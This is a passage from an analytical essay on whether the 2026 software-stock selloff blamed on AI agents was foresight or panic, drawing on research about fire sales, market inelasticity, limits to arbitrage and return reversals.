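| Many owners, after outflows above 10% | −13.6% | +17.5% |
| Many owners, whether or not they had outflows | A significant fall | No reversal |
| A few owners, after outflows above 5% | −2.9% | A modest reversal |

Prices recovered mainly when many owners had been forced to sell at the same time. After widespread selling in general, prices stayed down, as would be expected if managers sold because they had learned something. Even the ordinary fire-sale shares recovered only a little over half of their loss within a year, so some of their fall may have been justified.

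Managers who need cash still choose which shares to sell. According to *The Information in Fire Sales*, they tend to pick shares that short sellers have already bet against heavily, and those shares fall without recovering. A buyer who sees a fund selling off its shares in a software company therefore can't tell whether the fund needs money or knows something. Buyers are reasonably cautious as a result, which keeps the price low even when the sale was forced.

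Price drops can spread to companies whose shares nobody was forced to sell. Honkanen and Schmidt (2017), in *Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes*, found that similar companies' shares fell and recovered in the same pattern, at about a fifth of the size. Traders who see forced selling coming may also deepen the drops. Outflows tend to follow poor performance, and funds publish their holdings, so Dyakov and Verbeek tested shorting the shares that struggling funds were likely to sell next and found it very profitable on paper.

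Fire sales require owners who hold the same shares, as hedge funds often do. In February 2026 the chip equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials were among hedge funds' most crowded large American holdings, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Hedge Funds Short Enterprise Software Stocks Amid AI SaaS-pocalypse* (2026). Crowding could have deepened Lam's steep fall on 5 November if the same funds still owned the shares, but they may well have sold them in the nine months between.

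### How far a dollar moves prices

In standard financial models, selling pressure hardly moves prices. *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022) gives the example of a government fund that buys 10% of the American stock market. The models predict a price rise of less than 1%, because other investors would sell at slightly higher prices.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing one extra dollar in the market raises its total value by about $5. It attributes this to institutions that have to keep a roughly fixed proportion of their money in shares. For example, suppose one fund owns the entire market. It holds $80 of shares and $20 of cash, and its rules require 80% in shares. Clients withdraw $1, which leaves $19 of cash. To get back to 80%, the fund tries to sell $0.80 of shares, but there is nobody to buy them. The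 shares therefore have to fall in value by $4, five times what the fund tried to sell, to reach $76, which is 80% of the remaining $95.

Real markets have other buyers, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from data. Gabaix and Koijen measured how prices moved when large groups of investors, such as pension funds or households, traded for reasons of their own. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, repeated this with a revised method and twelve groups, and got almost the same answer, $5.05 per dollar. But the method's assumptions failed a test on this data, probably because the groups respond to prices in different ways. With only the six largest groups, which own more than 97% of the shares, the assumptions passed and the estimate rose to between $8.70 and $9.42. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, used the way individual orders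 move prices to estimate an effect of around one dollar per dollar. The highest estimate is about nine times the lowest, but all are at least ten times what the standard models imply.

A short comment in Marginal Revolution's *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021) objects that anyone could then earn high returns by watching other people trade. The objection is fair, but large funds disclose their trades only after a delay, which would limit the profit.

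van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, dispute the way this research measures investors' response to prices. Suppose a share is 10% too cheap. If the gap will close tomorrow, an investor should buy as much as possible. If it will take two years, the investor earns about 5% a year extra, and a modest purchase makes sense. An economist who sees only the modest purchase might conclude that investors ignore prices, when they are responding sensibly to a slow recovery. In one of their calculations, investors can trade daily and a price gap lasts two years on average. The usual method would then report 1/730 of investors' true responsiveness.

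This criticism bears more on how to interpret a large price effect than on whether one exists. Van Binsbergen and colleagues show that a permanent purchase could move the market's value by $2 or more for each dollar spent, even if investors faced no special obstacles. So a large effect alone is not evidence that anyone has made a mistake.

The estimates above are for the whole market, but software is only one industry. The effect is smaller for single companies because investors can easily switch to a similar share. Chaudhry (2026), discussing *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, summarises past research as finding that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%. Hahn and colleagues cite lower figures of 0.3 to 1.2%.

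If selling 1% of an industry's market value lowers its prices by 2 to 5%, the increase in software short positions up to 20 January, about 0.6% of market value, would have lowered prices by 1 to 3%. For selling alone to cause a 26% fall, investors would have had to sell roughly 5 to 13% of the industry to reluctant buyers. Short sellers sold far less than that. Owners may have sold much more, but a simpler explanation for much of the fall is that potential buyers had also become more pessimistic. When almost everyone lowers their estimate of what a share is worth, the price can drop a long way with little net selling.

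### The risk that a wrong price gets worse

Some investors must have thought software shares were too cheap in February 2026, but costs and risks can keep such investors from buying more. Economists call these *limits to arbitrage*. One is the risk that other investors become even more pessimistic.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, isolate that risk with an asset that has no other. It pays a certain dividend for ever and is worth exactly 1. Some of its owners are *noise traders*, who act on worthless information as if it were useful. The others are informed. Everyone buys in one period and must sell in the next, at whatever price the market then offers. The price today is

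**p = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)**

Here μ is the proportion of noise traders, r is the safe interest rate and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Noise traders misjudge next period's price by ρₜ. Their average error is ρ\*, and σ measures how much the error varies. The values below are illustrative: μ = 0.5, r = 5%, γ = 1, ρ\* = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, ρₜ has dropped to −0.20.

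| Part of the price | What it represents | Usual mood | Gloomy mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value of the dividends | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| μ(ρₜ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) | Today's mood compared with the usual one | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| μρ\*/r | Noise traders' usual optimism | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| −2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²) | Compensation for the risk that the mood changes | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Price | | 1.01 | 0.91 |

The price falls by about 10% even though the dividends are certain and informed investors know it. Their buying keeps the price from falling further, but they have to sell next period, when noise traders might be gloomier, so they stop before the price gets back to 1. The last term of the formula is the discount that all owners demand for this risk. It grows with the square of σ, so if noise traders' opinions became twice as changeable, the discount would rise from 0.09 to 0.36.

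In the model, informed investors hold back because they have to sell soon. An investor who could wait forever would buy the asset and collect the dividends. The model also requires the mistaken belief to affect many assets at once. If noise traders were wrong about one small company, informed investors could spread their money across many unrelated mistakes, and the risks would largely cancel out. A false story about one software company should therefore be easier to correct than a false story about all of them.

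Protection against further losses was expensive while software stocks were falling. Goyder reports that the cost of insuring against a 10% drop in a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, relative to the cost of betting on a rally, had reached its highest level since March 2020. Goldman's traders told clients that software looked oversold, but "no one is stepping in to defend the complex yet".

### A fund that is right and loses its clients

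Professional investors often have to sell early because they manage other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that correcting prices is mostly the job of a few specialists who invest clients' money, and that these specialists can become ineffective just when prices are furthest from the right level. Clients can't easily judge a manager's reasoning, so they judge the results. A manager who bought a cheap share that got cheaper therefore looks to them much like one who was wrong.

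Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $80. A fund invests all $100 million of its clients' money in it, and the price drops to $60 before it recovers.

| | Share price | Shares held | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund buys | $80 | 1.25 million | $100 million |
| The price falls further | $60 | 1.25 million | $75 million |
| Clients withdraw $30 million | $60 | 0.75 million | $45 million |
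| The price recovers | $100 | 0.75 million | $75 million |

The manager was right about the share, and if the clients had been patient, the fund would have ended with $125 million. Instead the clients received $105 million in total, including the $30 million they withdrew. To pay for those withdrawals, the fund sold half a million shares at $60, when each could have gained 67%, and so added to the selling that pushed the price down.

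Borrowing can force a fund to sell sooner. If the fund had also borrowed $100 million and bought twice as many shares, its shares would have been worth $150 million after the fall to $60, and only $50 million of that would have been its clients' money. If the lender required clients' money to cover half of the portfolio, the fund would have had to sell a third of its shares before any client had left.

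A manager who bought software shares in mid-January 2026 would have reported to clients at the end of March, when prices were close to their lowest. The recovery did not begin in earnest until late June. Nobody could have known in March that prices would recover, so clients who left then were not necessarily foolish.

A skilled investor may prefer to go along with a mistaken price for a while. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the boom of the late 1990s instead of betting against them, and avoided much of the later losses by reducing their holdings of particular shares before they fell. That evidence comes from a rising market. In a falling one, the equivalent would be to short a share that is already too cheap and buy it back just before it recovers. The hedge funds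 that added to their bets against software shares in February may have been doing this, but they may equally have believed that the shares were still overpriced.

### Where the errors should be largest

Baker and Wurgler expected the largest errors in shares that are hard to value, which are also risky to bet on. In 2006 they tested this with an index of investor sentiment that combined six signs of optimism:

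- how far closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares, trade below the value of what they own (a small gap suggests optimism)
- how much of the stock market changes hands in a year
- how many companies go public
- how much newly listed shares rise on their first day
- how much of companies' new financing comes from issuing shares instead of debt
- how much more investors pay for companies that pay dividends than for those that do not (a small premium suggests optimism)

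Baker and Wurgler first removed the part of each series that economic conditions such as growth and recessions could explain, then combined what remained into the single score that captured the most shared variation. When the score was low, shares in young, small, volatile and unprofitable companies later earned relatively high returns, which suggests that investors had pushed their prices too low. After high scores, these shares earned relatively low returns.

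Each component of the index could have another explanation. For example, more companies may go public because they have good projects to pay for, which the economic data may not fully capture. Trading volume also means something different now that computers do so much of the trading, and later versions of the index leave it out. The weights come from data for the whole study period, so an investor at the time could not have calculated the same score.

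The index is also a poor guide to a selloff in one industry because it measures the mood of the entire market. In early 2026 investors were selling software while buying chips, so optimism about chips could have hidden pessimism about software. Salesforce and Intuit also don't look much like the small, unprofitable companies that moved most with sentiment. But they resembled those companies in February in that nobody could say with much confidence what they would earn in 2032.

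## How and when prices come back

An investor who correctly judges a share to be too cheap can still earn very little, because the profit depends on how soon other people agree. In the earlier example of diagnostic expectations, an overreaction pushed a share down to 20 × D, and the price rose 11% to 22.2 × D as the error faded. The table shows that gain as a yearly return on top of the share's normal return.

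| Time the recovery takes | Extra return per year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 3 years | 3.6% |

The 52% figure holds only if the investor can find another such bargain every three months. Even so, a fund manager might accept a lot of risk for a recovery expected by the summer. Waiting three years is much less attractive, because clients may leave long before then.

### What makes a price recover

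Prices can recover because forced selling stops. Once funds have paid the clients who left and short sellers begin buying back the shares they borrowed, the price should rise without any news about the business. The rise should start within weeks or months of the last big withdrawals. The shares that struggling funds had sold most and short sellers had borrowed most should recover first, so a weak company's shares could rise as much as a strong one's.

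Company results can also contradict the story. If they do, share prices should jump on the days companies report, and companies with good results should recover first while the others stay down. The recovery may take several quarters, because one good quarter is weak evidence about a threat years away.

Prices can also recover when investors adopt a rival story. "AI agents need the data inside existing software" is as easy to repeat as "AI agents will replace existing software", and it gives investors a reason to buy based on the same facts. This change can happen at any time, without new company results. If it happens, all stocks labeled "software" should rise together, including those of companies that have reported nothing, and press coverage should become more positive before analysts raise their forecasts.

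These causes reinforce one another. Good results give journalists a new story, and rising prices push short sellers to buy back shares. A price can also rise because the business has improved since the selloff, in which case the lower price may have been right at the time.

### From days to years

The first three rows of the next table come from studies already described. The other rows come from *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 1985) and *Good News for Value Stocks* (La Porta, Lakonishok and colleagues, 1997).

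| Horizon | What had moved prices | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Tone of newspaper columns in recessions | More than half of a 12-basis-point effect disappeared within four trading days (García) |
| A month | Striking daily moves | Shares with the most striking falls earned 0.60% more than those with the most striking gains (Cosemans and Frehen) |
| A year | Forced selling by many funds | Shares regained 6.15% after a fall of 10.1% (Coval and Stafford) |
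| Three years | Three years of very poor returns | Shares beat the market by 19.6% (De Bondt and Thaler) |
| Five years | High or low prices compared with accounting value | Cheap shares beat expensive ones by 11 to 13% a year (La Porta and colleagues) |

The rows measure different things, so the sizes can't be compared directly, but the pattern in the timing is plausible. A passing mood wears off in days, a shortage of buyers eases in months, and investors seem to take years to change their minds about which companies will grow.

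### Past losers over three years

De Bondt and Thaler ranked shares on the New York Stock Exchange by how they had performed against the market over the previous three years. They then followed the 35 best and the 35 worst for another three years, and repeated this for 16 separate periods between 1933 and 1980. The former losers beat the market by 19.6%, and the former winners trailed it by 5.0%.

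That gap of 24.6 percentage points appeared slowly. After twelve months it was only 5.4 points, which could easily be chance. When De Bondt and Thaler picked winners and losers on a single year's returns, they found no reversal. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) found that winners tend to keep winning for a year after such a ranking, then lose part of that gain over the next two years. Nothing in this research suggests that a software index that fell for less than three months would recover within six months.

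The losers also regained less than a fifth of what they had lost relative to the market. Their monthly shortfalls had added up to about 106 points (a sum of monthly figures can exceed 100). A group of 35 such companies will include some that investors misjudged and others that really were in decline, and the average combines the two.

The main objection is that former losers earn more because they are riskier. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 and debts of $30, which leaves $70 for its shareholders. If the assets lose 10% of their value, the shareholders lose 14%. After some bad years the assets are worth $60, which leaves the shareholders $30, so the same 10% fall now costs them 20%. They could reasonably demand a higher return for the added risk.

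De Bondt and Thaler did check for risk. By the standard measure, the losers were less sensitive to the market than the winners. When the market moved 1%, the losers tended to move about 1.03% and the winners 1.37%. But the researchers measured this over the five years before they picked the shares, when the losers' prices had not yet finished falling, so the check would have missed some of the increase in risk. However, De Bondt found in related work that the two groups did not differ systematically in how much debt they carried, which weakens the objection.

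Both sides find it harder to explain why the losers earned nearly all of their extra return in January. Their gains in the three Januaries were 8.1%, 5.6% and 4.0%, or 17.7 of the 19.6 points. Investors who slowly realise they have been too gloomy have no reason to do so mainly in January, and the risk of owning a share doesn't jump then either. The usual explanation is that people sell losing shares in December to claim the loss for tax, and prices rebound when they stop. But the same shares rebounded again in later Januaries, as late as the fifth.

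### Corrections on days with company news

If investors have misjudged a company's prospects, its price should move most when the company reports figures that prove them wrong. La Porta and colleagues tested this on American shares from 1971 to 1993. They compared *value* shares, the tenth of the market priced lowest relative to accounting value, with *glamour* shares, the tenth priced highest. For each group, they added up the returns over the three days around every quarterly report.

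In the first year, value shares gained 3.5% on those days and glamour shares lost 0.5%. The four reports take up 12 trading days, about 5% of the year, but they produced a third of the year's gap between the two groups, or a little over a quarter after adjusting for company size. Value companies were still pleasantly surprising investors in the fifth year, though by about half as much.

Disappointment easily explains these returns, but a reward for risk does not. If shareholders earned a reward for holding shares through the uncertainty of a report, glamour shares should earn more on report days than on other days. They earned 6.6 basis points a day less.

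The result is weaker for companies the size of Salesforce. Among those larger than the New York Stock Exchange median, report days accounted for only 11 to 14% of the gap in each of the first three years, and only the second year's figure is statistically significant. La Porta and colleagues suggest that investors may price large companies more accurately. Another possibility is that analysts and journalists follow these companies so closely that news comes out between reports.

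*Anomalies and News* (Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff, 2018), a later and much larger test, examined 97 patterns that earlier studies had found in share returns, such as cheap shares outperforming expensive ones. The patterns were 50% stronger on days with company news and six times as strong on days when the company reported earnings.

In a 2017 draft, Engelberg and colleagues scored each share by the number of patterns that predicted a high return minus the number that predicted a low one. A share with a score of 10 earned an extra 3.8 basis points on an ordinary day, 5.6 on a day with a news story and 25.5 on a day with an earnings report. These gains did not reverse afterwards. Analysts had also forecast too little profit for the high-scoring companies and too much for the low-scoring ones. This is direct evidence of mistaken expectations and doesn't depend on any model of risk.

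Risk is an unlikely explanation for these numbers, because investors would have to demand more than eight times the usual extra return from some shares on the day of a report, then go back to normal the next day. Chance is more plausible. A researcher who searches through enough patterns will find some that worked by luck, and the shares involved will tend to have had good news, because good news is why they went up. To check for this, Engelberg and colleagues repeated the test using each pattern only in the years after its original study, and they still found the effect.

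Although a disproportionate share of the correction came on days with news, most of it probably came in small steps on days without any. Earnings reports fell on 1.1% of the days in the sample, and news stories on about 14%. Multiplying the daily gains by the number of days suggests that earnings days supplied about 7% of the total correction and all days with news about a quarter.

### Faded patterns and a fifteen-year wait

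All this evidence comes from the past, and the patterns may weaken as investors learn about them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 patterns beyond the years covered by the original studies. The average pattern earned 0.58% a month in those studies, 26% less after their data ended, and 58% less after publication.

The first drop sets an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. The further drop of 32 points probably came from people trading on what they had read. After publication, short sellers bet more heavily against the shares that a pattern marked as overpriced. If the returns had been a fair reward for risk, publication should not have changed them, because the risk would have remained. The decay therefore supports the view that prices were wrong, and it is also a reason to expect smaller errors now.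 Systematic strategies run by computers may have sped up the decay. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that for each year later a strategy was published, its performance relative to risk drops by about five percentage points more.

It is less clear that this applies to a selloff over AI. Traders can correct a pattern that has repeated for decades because they know roughly what they will earn, but nobody had a record of what happens to software shares when an AI agent learns to review contracts. McLean and Pontiff also compared four types of pattern and found that those based on valuation faded least, though the differences were small. Returns held up better where the shares were risky or expensive to trade.

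Prices can take many years to recover. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange where most American technology companies trade, closed at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. It did not close above its old peak until 23 April 2015. By then, someone who bought at the peak had only broken even, before dividends and inflation, while someone who bought at the low had more than quadrupled their money.

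If prices in March 2000 were too high, the crash corrected the mistake, and there was no reason for them to return to the old level until profits had grown enough to justify it. An investor who buys a fallen share needs an estimate of its value other than its former price. This matters for chip makers, whose index had more than doubled in the six months before its record in June 2026. In early December the index was less than six months past that record, far too soon to tell from the long-term studies whether it would recover.

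### What turned first in the software recovery

Sources disagree about when software shares began to recover. Jose dates the recovery to late June and credits strong earnings and partnerships with AI laboratories. *美股软件板块也将迎来“业绩大考” 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社), puts a second low on 23 July, when the industry was still down 22% for the year. It gained 24% over the following month. If both reports describe the same index, which was up 5% for the year on 6 October, about 70% of the recovery came in that month.

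Many of the companies also reported results that month. Microsoft announced its fastest cloud growth in four years on 30 July and had its largest one-day gain since 2008. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, rose nearly 30% after its results on 3 August. By late August, 13 software companies in the S&P 500 had reported. On average they had beaten forecasts by 10%, and only one had missed on revenue. The timing is consistent with prices recovering because results contradicted the story.

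Press coverage seems to have followed the rise in prices. The commentary by Henriques and two co-authors that called the selloff a misguided panic appeared on 26 August, after most of the rise. One article is thin evidence about press coverage as a whole, but the optimistic case was much older. 卜 reports in *“SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人！AI冲击七个月后，大量软件公司正在强势复苏*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the selloff as deeply illogical while it was happening. Investors had heard the optimistic case for months without acting on it.

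It is harder to tell whether forecasts or prices turned first, because the available forecasts of 2026 earnings growth date only from the end of March and early October. Analysts probably made some of their upward revisions in August, after companies had beaten their estimates.

Results alone can't account for the size of the rise, as the earlier calculation for the fund IGV suggested. 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026), which relays a broker's research, covers 49 software companies from the end of June to early October. The median share gained 45%. Expected earnings for the next twelve months rose 8%, and the price investors paid per dollar of those earnings rose 32%. Higher expected earnings explain only about a fifth of the gain.

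Salesforce's recovery had little to do with its reported figures. Its shares jumped 23% on 27 August, the day after it reported revenue growth of 11%, two points slower than in the previous quarter. Without its purchase of Informatica, growth was 6.4%. Investors responded to the company's forecast that this underlying growth would pick up slightly in the second half of the year, according to 中财网's *华尔街再度爱上软件股* (2026). ServiceNow, the design software maker Figma and the work-planning company Asana also rose on the news. Salesforce had been growing faster in the spring, when its shares were near their lowest, so investors seem to have changed their minds when the results came out more than because of them.

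The differences between companies also suggest that investors changed their opinion of software as a whole. In the broker's sample, the median security company gained 58%, and the median maker of infrastructure software, the programs that other programs run on, gained 51%. Revenue growth had sped up and profit margins had widened in both groups. Software for business tasks gained 40%, and software built for a single industry gained 36%. Investors did reward better results, but even the weakest group rose by more than a third.

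Some companies missed the rebound. In early September, Monday.com, which sells work-planning tools that customers might build for themselves with AI, was still down 35% for the year, and Intuit was down 48%, 卜 reports. If the end of forced selling had been the main cause of the rebound, shares that had fallen this far should have been among the first to recover.

Forced selling may still have played a part. A popular trade earlier in the year was to own chip makers and short software companies, and investors closing it would have had to buy software and sell chips. From 23 July to late August, a broad software index gained 19% while the chip index lost 4.9%. But chip shares had been falling since late June, a month before software turned, so the two sides did not reverse together. The number of software shares on loan would be better evidence than prices. A sharp drop in that number in July,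 before the companies reported, would suggest that short sellers started the recovery by buying shares back. If the drop came in August, they were probably reacting to the recovery.

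## When the story is right: telling foresight from panic

The people who sold software shares in February 2026 can make a good case for selling, even though prices later recovered. If AI is going to damage a business, its share price should fall before its earnings do. The company in the price formula has a discount rate of 9% and cash growing at 5% a year. Suppose investors learn that its cash will grow as planned for ten years and then fall to zero, because AI will have replaced its product. Its shares should lose 69% of their value that day, even though the company will report good results for another ten years.

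The selloff in Chegg's shares in May 2023 was justified and, if anything, too small. Chegg, an American company, sells homework help to students by subscription. On 1 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, it reported quarterly revenue slightly above analysts' estimates, but its chief executive gave investors an unusually definite warning that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. The shares lost almost half their value the next day, falling to about $9. Chegg's yearly revenue then fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and the shares ended 2024 below $2.

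Chegg is a famous case because the story came true. The day Chegg's shares fell, Pearson, which sells textbooks and exams, dropped about 15% on the same fear, and the language app Duolingo dropped about 10%. By the end of 2024, both traded well above their prices before the drop.

Sellers could also point to the record of AI forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records, were as far off as the general public, and AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. An investor who trusted the usual forecasts in February would probably have expected capable agents too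 late. But a mathematics score is weak evidence about whether a hospital will cancel its payroll software. Todd also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July, more than superforecasters had expected by December, which weakened the case for selling chip shares in the summer.

### The companies that computers displaced

*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of all American shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed low for ten years. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argue that investors foresaw the computer revolution. Established companies were not ready to use the new technology, so their shares fell right away, while the firms that would use it were still private or did not exist yet. Intel had developed its second chip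 by late 1972, but Microsoft did not go public until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

Investors in February 2026 were in a similar position. They could sell Salesforce, but they could not buy Anthropic until November.

The argument needs three assumptions, which Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000) set out in a working paper: investors expected the computer revolution by early 1973, established companies resisted it, and the threat of takeover was too weak to make them change until the mid-1980s. Jovanovic offers three pieces of evidence. Stocks in industries that relied heavily on information technology fell furthest in 1973 and 1974. Households saved less, as people do when they expect to be richer later. Small companies' shares did almost four times as well as the S&P 500 between 1974 and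 1982, perhaps because large companies were slower to adapt.

The usual explanation for the crash is the oil shock of 1973. Jovanovic argues that expensive oil should have hurt current earnings more than later ones, so stock prices should have risen relative to earnings. Instead, the price of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times earnings to 7.5 times in two years. Stocks in industries that used a lot of oil also fell no further than others.

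That reply works only if investors expected oil to become cheap again. Inflation is another possible explanation, since consumer prices rose 11% in 1974 and investors may have demanded much higher returns. The hardest assumption to accept is that investors in 1973 foresaw the computer revolution, because the main evidence for it is the fall in stock prices that it is supposed to explain. The pattern across industries gives it some support but can't show what investors were thinking.

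Even so, if Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, more than ten years passed between the fall in prices and when many of the new competitors joined the stock market. Someone who checked in 1975 whether computer firms were taking the incumbents' customers would probably have found little sign of it, and might have concluded that the sellers had panicked.

### How good news can bring prices down

Shares in the winning technology can also soar and then collapse without anyone having made a mistake. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how in a model with a large "old economy" and a tiny "new economy" that tries out an invention. Nobody knows how much the invention would raise productivity if everyone used it. People watch the new economy, update their estimate, and adopt the invention everywhere only if the expected yearly gain is at least

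**−log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²**

Here κ is the fraction of capital lost in converting to the new technology, γ measures dislike of risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is slightly less than the number of years left to benefit from the gain. With κ at 10%, γ at 4, A at 17 and σ at two percentage points, adoption requires an estimated gain of 1.6% a year. If people learn enough to halve σ, the required gain falls to 0.9%. Learning therefore makes adoption more likely even when the estimated gain does not change.

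At first, the invention's failure would hurt only a small industry. Investors can reduce that risk by holding other shares, so they ask for little extra return. Once adoption looks likely, everybody's wealth depends on the invention, so nobody can avoid the risk. Investors then demand a higher return on all shares, especially those of the new economy.

Under the price formula, if good news about an invention raises a company's expected growth from 5% to 6%, the price climbs from 25 to 33 times next year's cash. If adoption then becomes likely and the discount rate rises from 9% to 11%, the price falls to 20 times, even though all the news about the technology has been good.

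The evidence fits the internet boom fairly well. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the whole market doubled between 1997 and 2002, its volatility tripled, and both peaked in 2002, when prices hit bottom. Pástor and Veronesi find a similar pattern in American railway shares, which fell further than other shares before and during 1857, soon after the railways began expanding west of the Mississippi. But there was also a banking panic in 1857, and two episodes are limited evidence.

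The model also shows why hindsight can mislead. People call something a technological revolution only if it succeeded, and investors at the time could not know that it would. In the model, investors never expect prices to fall. The boom and bust are obvious only afterwards, and no one could have profited by predicting them.

### What a 26% fall implied

We can work out from a price what investors would have to believe to pay it. The table again starts with a company worth 25 times next year's cash flow, and each row gives a belief that would explain the whole fall by itself.

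| What investors came to believe | Software index, down 26% | Chip index, down 35.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth will be lower | 3.6% instead of 5% | 2.8% instead of 5% |
| The risk calls for a higher return | 10.4% instead of 9% | 11.2% instead of 9% |
| The company may lose everything now | 26% chance | 36% chance |
| Its cash may stop after ten years | 38% chance | 52% chance |
| Its cash may stop after twenty years | 55% chance | 75% chance |

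The growth row is less dramatic than the name "SaaSpocalypse" suggests. A company that grows at 3.6% instead of 5% is about a quarter smaller after twenty years than it would have been, but still twice its present size. Investors could have paid about $80 for the software fund IGV, 32% below its peak, while believing that two software companies in three would be fine. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* claims that the fund was priced for extinction at that level, but a price that assumed extinction would have been close to zero.

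The beliefs in the rows for delayed losses are harder to defend. To justify the fall, an investor who thought AI would take twenty years to destroy the business had to be more than 50% sure that it would. Eleven plugins seem like weak evidence for that much certainty about most software companies, though investors may have held milder versions of several of these beliefs at once.

### Whether investors demand more for AI risk

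The discount-rate row assumes that investors want extra return for holding shares exposed to AI, in which case economists say the risk is priced. Shen (2026) looked for this extra return in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025. A computer sorted the articles into topics, and Shen matched these to categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. This gave daily measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm, which includes job losses.

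Shen estimated how strongly each share's returns moved with surprises in each kind of news. Every month she sorted the shares into five groups by this exposure and recorded their returns the next month. Only exposure to misinformation news was reliably followed by higher returns. The most exposed fifth earned 0.49 to 0.57% a month more than the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The peaks in this news came mostly from events such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so Shen interprets it as a measure of clarity about AI policy.

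Two details weaken the result. Before those adjustments, the gap was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. The difference in exposure between the top and bottom fifths also shrank by about 95% in the month when Shen measured returns, and it is odd for investors to be rewarded for a risk that has largely gone.

Shares exposed to news about job losses and other social and economic harm earned no measurable reward. That counts against explaining the software selloff by a higher discount rate, since the threat to seats comes from the threat to office jobs. But Shen points out that this category mixes different stories. News about data centres' demand for electricity may be good for chip makers while news about layoffs is bad for software companies, and the effects could cancel out. The articles also end in December 2025, before either selloff of 2026. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors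 start to demand a reward only when wide adoption becomes likely, so a risk they ignored in 2024 could reasonably have moved prices in 2026.

### Share prices around AI launches

Several event studies from 2026 measure how shares reacted to particular AI products. Sharma (2026), in *The Gross Margin Paradox*, examines the shares of 135 software companies in 18 countries after Anthropic released its Cowork plugins on 30 January. Their average abnormal return, meaning the actual return minus the return the benchmark would predict, reached −21.3%.

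Investors seem to have sold indiscriminately at first and distinguished between companies later. On the day itself, the companies that fell most were those whose shares usually moved most with the market. Over five days, companies with high gross margins (the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product) did worst. Over thirty days, debt mattered most.

Sharma calls the finding on margins a paradox, because investors usually take a high gross margin as a sign of protection from competitors. She suggests it may instead mean that a company's value lies in software that AI can copy. Another reason is that the same loss of revenue cuts profit more when the gross margin is higher. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $100 million and a profit of $20 million, and both lose a tenth of their revenue while their overheads stay the same. With a gross margin of 85%, profit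 falls by $8.5 million, or 43%. With a gross margin of 50%, it falls by $5 million, or 25%. An investor who feared lost seats therefore had good reason to sell high-margin companies first.

The average of −21.3% can't be the effect of the plugins alone, because any thirty-day window starting on 30 January also includes Anthropic's security tool and Citrini's memo. All 135 companies also faced the same news on the same dates, so they are closer to one observation than to 135.

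*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how the shares of 31 companies reacted to AI news from January to March 2026. Eight service old computer systems, sixteen are financial companies that depend on such systems, and seven are for comparison. The clearest reaction came around 24 February. Trading picked up, but prices fell steeply in only some cases, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models. The sample is tiny, and the main three-day window includes 23 February, when Citrini's memo and other news were also moving prices.

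In a broader test, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts American companies by how closely their shares had followed the use of AI over the previous 13 weeks. Around releases by the leading AI laboratories, the shares that followed AI use most closely beat the others by about 1.1% over three days, compared with about 0.3% around other developers' releases. The effect is modest and in the expected direction. The date used for DeepSeek's R1 is questionable, though, because it is 27 January 2025, when the market noticed the model, instead of the release a week earlier. Choosing the day on which prices moved biases the test towards finding an effect.

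That week's delay appears not to have happened again. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, and finds that markets responded to Kimi K3 almost at once. Investors may have learned to watch for such releases. A quick response can still be too large or too small, and the paper warns that both periods contained a lot of other news.

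### Four tests of the selloffs

Foresight and panic should leave different traces in later prices, forecasts and results.

| Question | If sellers foresaw damage | If sellers panicked |
|---|---|---|
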